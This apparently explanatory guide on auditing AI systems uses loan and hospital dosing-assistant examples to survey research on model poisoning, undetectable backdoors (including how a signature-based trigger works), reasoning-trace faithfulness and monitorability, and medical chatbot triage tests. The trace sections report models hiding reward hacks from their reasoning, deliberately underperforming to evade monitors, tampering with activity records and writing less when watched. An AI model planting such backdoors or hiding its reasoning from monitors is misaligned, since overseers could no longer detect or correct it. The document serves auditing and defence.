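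Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found a more effective use for the weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, they fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own habit. The add-on raised the auditor's success to 59% on the AuditBench models, which come from the same original model. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for text completion, which leaves the add-on with almost no lead. With the add-on, a rebuilt version of the model from Anthropic's auditing game described 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them.

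Output testing has failed badly on narrower flaws. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a hidden loyalty that auditors couldn't detect from answers unless they already knew whom the models favoured. Even then the results were hard to interpret, because an untrained model sometimes looked loyal too. A bank that suspects its assistant of favouring one lender's products can test for that directly. If it didn't know which lender to suspect, it would have to test every one, and it might still miss a loyalty to something other than a lender.

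### Signs of poisoning in the weights

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers about real patients' notes. The answers discouraged vaccination, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. GPT-4o recommended the Covid-19 vaccine for 99.5% of test patients after fine-tuning on good answers, but only 20.4% after fine-tuning on the harmful ones.

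The poisoning barely changed scores on medical benchmarks, which didn't test what the attackers had altered. On licensing exam questions, the vaccine model scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart, and the model poisoned to order scans scored slightly higher than its counterpart. The largest drop in nine comparisons was 6.5 points. An auditor wouldn't have needed the weights to find the vaccine model's flaw, since a few dozen questions about vaccination would have revealed it.

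Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B with LoRA on three datasets in which none, half or all of the answers were harmful. The largest weights that LoRA added tended to be larger when more of the answers were harmful. Yang and colleagues warn that an auditor can't tell whether one model's weights are unusually large without a clean model for comparison. It is also unclear whether a small share of harmful answers would leave a detectable sign in the weights.

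An attacker might be able to remove the sign and keep most of the poisoning's effect by shrinking the largest weights. Yang and colleagues tried this as a repair, shrinking those weights until their distribution resembled that of a clean add-on. It worked best for X-rays, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 72%. Other harmful behaviours were more persistent.

An attacker can also plant falsehoods in a model without touching its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical statements by directly changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The changed models repeated the falsehoods even when the questions were reworded, while a general measure of how well they predicted text stayed the same. Searching the training data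 would not have revealed the attack, because the falsehoods were never in it.

If the hospital's supplier started from an open-weight model, the auditor can subtract the original weights from the supplier's. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, every difference should be zero. A change confined to one layer would be suspicious if the supplier said it had fine-tuned the whole model. The subtraction can't show what a change does, so the auditor would still have to question the assistant or use other tools.

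### Flaws that no inspection can find

An auditor can't find some flaws even with the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's decisions. It then charges applicants to learn which tiny changes to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, will guarantee approval.

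Their first construction works on any model and defeats output testing. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier checks whether certain digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it gives the decision the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. To find an application that exposes the backdoor, the auditor would have to forge a signature. With a 128-bit signature, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The proof assumes that signatures are secure and that the auditor has realistic computing power. It doesn't cover an auditor who can read the model and might notice the signature check.

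Their second construction defeats inspection too, but only for two simple types of model. One type, called random Fourier features, first turns an application *x* into many numbers of the form

cos(2π(*w* · *x* + *b*))

where each *w* is a list of random numbers and each *b* a random number. Training then learns how to weight these cosines, and the sign of the weighted sum decides the loan. The dishonest company chooses a secret list *s* and picks every *w* so that *w* · *s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. To anyone who doesn't know *s*, the numbers in *w* look random.

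Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an auditor with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell this model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proof for the other type, a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

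Commercial language models have many layers, and training adjusts their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this matters because the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which defines what an honest model looks like and so what the tampered one must match. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input and consist of random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not turn small changes in their input into very large changes in their output, or the reverse. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

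Every network of this kind has pairs of very different inputs that it treats as almost identical. An honest trainer can't feasibly find any of these pairs, but a dishonest trainer can set up the first layer so that they know a pair for every input. The resulting weights are statistically so close to an honest trainer's that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Language models don't normally meet the first condition.

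*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only those the developer has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that they still work but nobody can see how. The method relies on a form of obfuscation that is still impractical, and an auditor could refuse to certify a scrambled model.

The proofs concern trainers who control more than the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only choose the labels on poisoned training examples. For the attack to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker couldn't install a rule too hard for that auditor to learn. But the auditor would need examples of the trigger,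 which the weights don't supply. Kaneko says these might come from deliberate attacks by testers or investigations of past incidents.

If the trainer is dishonest, supervising the training may help an auditor more than inspecting the result. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the company uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, although such proofs need much more computing than the training alone. The bank could also disrupt a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to each application before the classifier processes it. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the company sells, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can design its backdoor to survive it.

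## Can the model's written reasoning serve as evidence?

Anyone can read a model's reasoning trace, while studying its weights takes special tools. But the reason a model writes down is not necessarily the one that determined its decision. The bank's model might write, "The applicant had no job for five months last year, so her income is unreliable," and then refuse the loan for a different reason.

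An auditor might use a trace to explain one answer, such as why the bank refused this applicant, or search thousands of traces for warning signs, such as a remark about an applicant's ethnicity or a plan to mislead a nurse. Traces that explain answers poorly can still help with the search. A trace that leaves out the deciding factor fails as an explanation, but if a model intends sabotage in 200 conversations and writes this down in only 50, an auditor who reads all 200 traces will still find out. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one model described its hidden goal only in its trace.

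OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a reasoning trace needs to be monitorable, and nobody has to establish that it is faithful. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. According to AISI, the reader is typically another AI that reviews the model's actions and reasoning.

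Finding nothing in the traces is much weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 of the bank's traces and none mentions ethnicity. By the rule of three, the model mentions it in at most about 0.1% of cases. If the model mentions an influence only a quarter of the time, ethnicity could still have affected up to about 0.4% of decisions. The auditor therefore needs to know roughly how often the traces omit an influence.

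### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) does this with medical questions and closed-source models. It asks each question once unchanged and once with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The hint is right in one condition and wrong in the other. The paper measures how often the answer changes, how often the model picks the suggested option, and how often its explanation mentions the hint.

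For the dosing assistant, an auditor could add "the ward pharmacist thinks yes" to 1,000 questions whose correct answer is no. Suppose 200 answers change from no to yes, and the traces for 50 of those mention the pharmacist. The disclosure rate, meaning the share of changed answers whose traces mention the hint, is then 25%. Some answers may have changed by chance. If 20 answers change when the auditor repeats the questions without the hint, the hint probably caused about 180 of the changes, and the disclosure rate is closer to 28%.

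Auditors can calculate this rate differently. Dividing by all 1,000 traces, including those where the hint had no effect, measures something different. Mentioning the hint is also weaker than admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, a trace containing "the pharmacist thinks yes, but I will check the interval myself" mentions the hint while denying that it mattered.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the answer switches to an option hinted at in the question, while the trace stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. In a faithful trace, information from the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning. But the model can still read the whole question when it writes the answer, so the hint can affect the answer directly.

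The best-known early figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude disclosed the hint in its trace 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. In another experiment, reported in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and two other models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training. But that experiment used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion, on one benchmark.

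A low disclosure rate may partly reflect how easy hints are to use. A model can copy "option B" without working anything out, so it has little need to mention the hint. On a harder problem, the model may have to write down its calculations in its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns that monitoring the trace can fail even then. The paper distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. For example, a trace could show every step of a loan calculation but omit that the model chose a pessimistic income estimate because of the applicant's name.

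Auditors can also find unfaithful traces without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it differently each time. The bank's auditor could ask whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, and then ask the reverse. If the model says yes both times, citing A's debts in one trace and B's short work history in the other, at least one of those arguments did not determine the answer. According to the paper, models trained to reason at length are more faithful overall, but not entirely so.

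### Editing medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a more thorough test on medical questions. They changed clinical details in questions from four benchmarks, for example by swapping the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or replacing "acute" with "chronic". They then checked whether each trace mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed.

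In one question, researchers replaced acute mountain sickness with chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness" and recommended the same drug as before. Across the 11 models whose reasoning traces the researchers could read, the trace did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases on average. When a language model judged whether the trace took account of the edit, the figure was 74.3%.

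These figures exaggerate the problem, because most of the edits didn't require a new answer. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. A good doctor might also leave a patient's age out of an explanation if the age made no difference. The mountain sickness trace is a clearer failure, since it discusses a condition the question was no longer about.

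Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces. They deleted steps, changed decisive words or cut the trace short, then removed the answer and had the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed. For nine of the 11 models, between 64% and 93% of answers stayed the same after at least one of three cuts, which kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. The model could still see the question, so it may have solved the problem again. If so, it didn't need the original trace. The models were also no less accurate when the researchers didn't ask them to reason step by step.

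*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports another medical experiment, in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the model's answer when removed, and removing steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. This test can miss steps that matter. For example, if a trace states the dosing interval twice, deleting either statement alone may not change the answer.

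Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the models whose traces Xu and colleagues read were small or old, with at most 14 billion weights. The hospital's auditor shouldn't apply the 72.9% to a current commercial assistant, but could copy the method and improve on it by making edits that change the correct answer. In the paracetamol question, moving the first dose from 8 a.m. to 5 a.m. makes a second dose at noon acceptable. The possible results are:

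| | Answer changes to yes | Answer stays no |
|---|---|---|
| Trace uses 5 a.m. | The answer fits the written reasoning | The model noted the new time but still got the answer wrong |
| Trace still uses 8 a.m. | The written reasoning can't explain the answer | The model missed the new time |

An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell the two rows apart. Even the top left result doesn't prove that the trace produced the answer, but if it holds over hundreds of edits, the auditor has more reason to trust the trace on questions of this kind.

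### Models that need to write less

A trace is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it, because some of the working must then appear in the text, even if the model leaves other parts out. In the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

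To measure how much a model can do without writing, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider set of tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It gives AISI's mathematics figure as 30 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

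A nurse can work out in a few seconds whether six hours have passed since the last dose. A model that can solve math problems that take a person half an hour, without writing out any steps, doesn't need a written trace to answer this question, so any trace it does write may have little to do with how it reached the answer. For a corporate loan application that takes an analyst two days, the model probably still has to write out much of its work, so the auditor can expect to learn more from the trace.

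OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to improvements in pretraining, the long first stage of training that comes before fine-tuning. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which they calculate from the penalty of −log *p* that the model receives for each word:

perplexity = e^(average penalty)

An average penalty of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's design also improved this ability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it do more reasoning without writing, although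 OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress brings this loss of visibility. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. An auditor could use these figures to judge in advance which of the bank's questions are hard enough for a trace to be informative.

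Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control their traces even when told that someone was monitoring them. In newer tests by AISI, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests gave explicit instructions, they don't show how often models hide something unprompted. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro already controlled its trace better than any current model does, but nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

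Developers can teach a model to hide its reasoning without meaning to. Cheng quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon that describes a small experimental training run in which the scoring took the model's reasoning into account. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, and signs of hacking in the solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was left out of the scoring, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

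If an auditor finds 100 admitted hacks, the true number is therefore about 113 at the first rate of silence and 157 at the second. An auditor who plans to rely on traces should ask the developer whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised their content.

Traces from the newest models still reveal some misconduct. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI states that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its trace. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. Yet 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent. It also reports that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching, so an auditor shouldn't tell a system that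 someone will read its traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called traces a promising but fragile opportunity for oversight and advised developers to use them alongside other methods. Clean traces are becoming weaker evidence that a system has no hidden flaw, though incriminating ones are still strong evidence that it has one.

### Raw trace, summary or nothing

An auditor may never see the reasoning traces that these experiments examined. Even Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate their main figure for the three commercial models they tested, because they didn't have the traces. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the access to reasoning that AI companies offered customers in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full trace, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default. OpenAI returned summaries and the number of tokens in the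 reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Google displayed the model's thinking beside the answer in one of its cloud consoles.

A hospital can keep every reasoning trace in full if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. If it buys access to a commercial model instead, it has to request whatever reasoning the developer offers and save it when the model answers, because asking the question again later produces new reasoning, which may differ from the original even if the model hasn't changed.

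Davies and Bearman consider some reasons for withholding traces legitimate. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Publishing traces could also make them less reliable, because a developer whose customers can read embarrassing remarks in the reasoning has a motive to train the model not to write them. Google's experiment shows what can happen after such training. These arguments are stronger against publishing raw traces than against showing them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

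A summary avoids those problems, but nobody outside the company can check it against the original. Suppose the raw trace reads, "This postcode has many recent immigrants, so the risk is higher," and the summary reads, "The model considered the applicant's location and finances." The summary is accurate, but an auditor who saw only the summary would miss the most important evidence in the case. Davies and Bearman add that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's own scores for faithfulness or monitoring without the traces used to calculate them.

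A developer could let the auditor compare a sample of summaries with the raw reasoning on the developer's machines. If the auditor draws 300 at random and finds no serious omission, the rate of such omissions is probably below 1%. The auditor must choose the sample, and the developer must have kept the original traces. Without such a check, an auditor can cite a summary only as the developer's account of the reasoning. Even then, a count of zero reasoning tokens shows that there is no separate trace to request and that any reasons the model gave are part of the answer.

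### From a stated reason to a tested cause

Traces are most useful to the bank's auditor as a source of ideas to test. In a loan application with 40 fields, the auditor could change any one of 40 fields or any of 780 pairs, and each field can take different values. If a trace lists a five-month gap in employment as the reason for a rejection, the auditor can change that field first. A trace may also include a possible cause that nobody would have thought to test. For example, if it includes a comment that the applicant applied at three in the morning and may be desperate for money, the auditor can submit the same application at noon.

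To test whether the employment gap contributed to the refusal, the auditor resubmits the application 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the gap filled, using the same model version and instructions. If the bank's system refuses 18 of the originals and 5 of the altered copies, the gap clearly contributed. If it refuses 18 of each, the gap may be irrelevant, or the applicant's debts may have been enough for a refusal on their own. The auditor can tell which by lowering the debts and resubmitting the application with and without the gap. If filling the gap reduces refusals only when the debts are lower, both the gap and the debts counted against her.

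*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) makes the comparison more systematic. It treats a model's explanations of its own credit assessments as "unverified rationales" and compares them with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the facts that produced it. Suppose a model puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 10%. The estimate rises to 14% if the auditor substitutes the income of the applicant being assessed, to 20% if the auditor substitutes that applicant's debts instead, and to 30% with both. Income adds 4 points if the auditor changes it first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7 points. Debts add 10 points if changed first and 16 if changed second, so their SHAP value is 13. The two values add up to the full 20-point difference. A model that named income as its main reason would be describing its own behaviour poorly, because debts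 raised its estimate more.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to written questions, checking whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines models that explain another program's credit decisions, and concludes that they are better suited to describing measured influences than to replacing the measurement. A bank could therefore measure what drove a refusal, then ask a model to describe it to the applicant.

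The evidence required therefore depends on what the auditor wants to write in the audit file:

| Entry in the file | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model cited the employment gap when it refused this applicant | The raw trace, stored at the time with the model version |
| The gap contributed to the refusal | Repeated runs with and without the gap |
| The model remarked on ethnicity in 12 of 5,000 decisions | The raw traces of all 5,000 decisions |
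| Changing the applicant's name does not change the decision | Paired applications; clean traces add little |

The third entry doesn't show that ethnicity changed any of the 12 decisions, or that it had no effect on the other 4,988. The auditor should alter the signs of ethnicity in the 12 applications and in a random sample of the rest, then resubmit them. If tests show that the employment gap had no effect on the refusal, the auditor should record that in the file too, because the bank may have given the applicant a reason that didn't affect its decision.

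## What do medical uses require an auditor to see?

A hospital might reasonably ask why anyone needs to see inside an AI dosing assistant, as long as a trial shows that patients do well when nurses use it. Hospitals have long given patients drugs without fully understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, and pharmacologists still disagree about how paracetamol does.

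### The comparison with drugs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that because medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than checking that it is accurate. Relying on a convincing explanation can even harm patients. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

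In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to current methods of explaining a medical AI's output. One common technique colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected a model's diagnosis. The colours may highlight a patch of lung, but a doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to a texture produced by the X-ray machine. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather put the effort into testing models thoroughly on patients.

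Rudin (2019) agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that people shouldn't use such models for high-stakes decisions. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and test results, a model simple enough to read often predicts about as well as a complicated one. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word is a clue to how sick someone is. A model like that could do well in a trial at one hospital and badly at another that labels its images differently.

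Nobody knows how to build a readable model that answers free-form questions as well as a large language model, but the hospital could follow Rudin's advice for part of the job. The language model would extract the drug, the amount and the time of the last dose from the nurse's question, and a short ordinary program would compare them with the drug guide. An auditor could read the whole program and focus testing on the extraction.

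The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. A tablet made next year will contain the same compound as those in the trial, but by then the assistant may have a new model, new instructions and a revised drug guide. The hospital may also start using the assistant on children's wards after a trial on adults. A trial samples ordinary patients, so it would probably miss a flaw that only one brand name triggers. The poisoned models that Alber and colleagues trained passed medical benchmarks for a similar reason.

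Drug regulators also look at more than trial results. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what the drug contains and how it is made, and the FDA can inspect the factory. The FDA therefore knows what is in a drug even if nobody knows how it works. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a record of the data, training and model version behind it, which an auditor can get only through outside-the-box access. Anyone who accepts this comparison should want audits to include more than output testing.

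### Two older audits of prediction programs

Two well-known medical audits show what different kinds of access can reveal. Both concern older programs that give each patient a score rather than answer questions.

Epic, a large supplier of health-record software to American hospitals, sells a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the program's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals with the patients' records. Epic had reported an AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without, between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

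At the alert threshold they examined, the program flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more of them and raised more false alarms, but it wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. The program flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

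The researchers could test the program without Epic's code, using its scores and the patients' records, both of which the hospital had. This is output testing, but no outsider could have done it, because the correct answers were in those confidential records. The method also didn't show why the program did so much worse than Epic had reported.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were able to explain the fault they found in a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients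 among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer had trained the program to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found no bias.

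Patients' health records were enough to reveal the unequal treatment, but explaining it required knowing what the program was trained to predict. Knowing this also suggested a fix, and when the researchers trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%. An auditor should always ask for the training target, because a developer can disclose it in one sentence without handing over code or weights. For instance, the dosing assistant's developer might have trained it on nurses' ratings of its answers, and nurses in a hurry may give higher ratings to answers that say yes.

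### A health chatbot on trial

According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product dedicated to such questions, on 7 January 2026, and a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

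The team used the same web page as patients, so the test covered the whole product and needed no help from OpenAI. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the team submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it chose seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

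Those 64 answers came from only four written cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency, so the 52% error rate doesn't apply to emergencies in general. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small test of general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended hospital care for all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one.

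The Mount Sinai test's findings on suicide risk are harder to dismiss. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a suicide helpline number. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. Across 14 suicide-related cases, it appeared in only four. The testers could show that the safeguard was inconsistent just by asking questions, but to find out why, an auditor would need to see the rule or model that triggers the banner, which only OpenAI can provide.

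Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the emergency figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They put the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed how the questions were worded and how the models had to answer. On the four emergency cases, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers that underestimated the urgency |
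|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters only | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

Two of the six models also marked all the free-text answers, including their own, by converting them into letters. Every answer they marked as too relaxed was one they had put in the 24-to-48-hour category. For one of the ketoacidosis cases, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. A doctor reviewed 23 free-text answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and rated 20 as safe. That doctor also doubted that the patient in the asthma case needed to go to the emergency department.

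The format could also push results in the opposite direction. On another asthma case, which AI models had drafted under a doctor's direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces because they couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so their results don't establish that the product is safe. They do show that to interpret a headline error rate, an auditor also needs the questions, the full answers and the marking rules, all of which both teams have published.

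### Why the user belongs in the audit

In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient hadn't yet said, such as a glucose reading. A real patient could reply, and the chatbot could then change its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore recommend tests with several turns, in which the auditor writes the patient's replies in advance. In a test of the dosing assistant, the script might have the nurse mention a cold remedy taken at 10 a.m., but only if the assistant asks about other medicines. An assistant would then fail for not asking.

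A script still assumes that people give complete answers and understand the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to controlled studies in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when a chatbot was right. They infer that patients would probably fare worse with ChatGPT Health than the researchers' own carefully written cases suggest. The cases alone can't confirm this, because a clearer description doesn't always help. In the Mount Sinai test, adding test results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but the chatbot underestimated slightly more of the emergencies.

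Omissions can easily outweigh the model's own mistakes. Consider only questions about doses that the drug guide forbids, and suppose the assistant wrongly approves 2% of them when it has all the facts. In one question in ten, however, the nurse doesn't know about a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and the assistant, knowing nothing of it either, approves the dose. The rate of wrongful approvals is then

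0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

A test with complete questions would give a figure of 2%. If nurses spot and ignore half of the wrongful approvals, 5.9% of these questions still end in an overdose. However much access the developer gives, an auditor can't learn from the model how often nurses leave out information or override wrongful approvals. The evidence is in the hospital's conversation logs, its records of the doses patients received, and direct observation on the ward.

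The assistant's confidence ratings may not help nurses decide when to override it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to state their confidence in each assessment. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated. If the hospital's assistant does the same, its ratings will give nurses no reason to check its wrong answers more carefully.

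### What American rules ask for

Whether the FDA regulates the dosing assistant depends partly on who uses it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. The FDA interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it revised in January. Software for patients or caregivers can still count as a device, so the FDA might regulate the same assistant when patients use it but not when nurses do.

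According to the law firm Covington (2026), one condition of the exemption is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA will also ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

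This condition doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Suppose the nurse's screen reads, "Last dose 8 a.m., minimum interval six hours, next dose from 2 p.m." The nurse can check each part against the patient's chart and the drug guide, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. An auditor can check the screens without access to the model's weights. To find out whether nurses review the basis for a recommendation, the auditor could include wrong recommendations in a training exercise and count how many the nurses catch.

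Where the FDA does treat AI software as a device, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" under guidance that the agency finalised in August 2025. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An auditor should therefore ask for the plan and a list of the updates made under it, because the version in use may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

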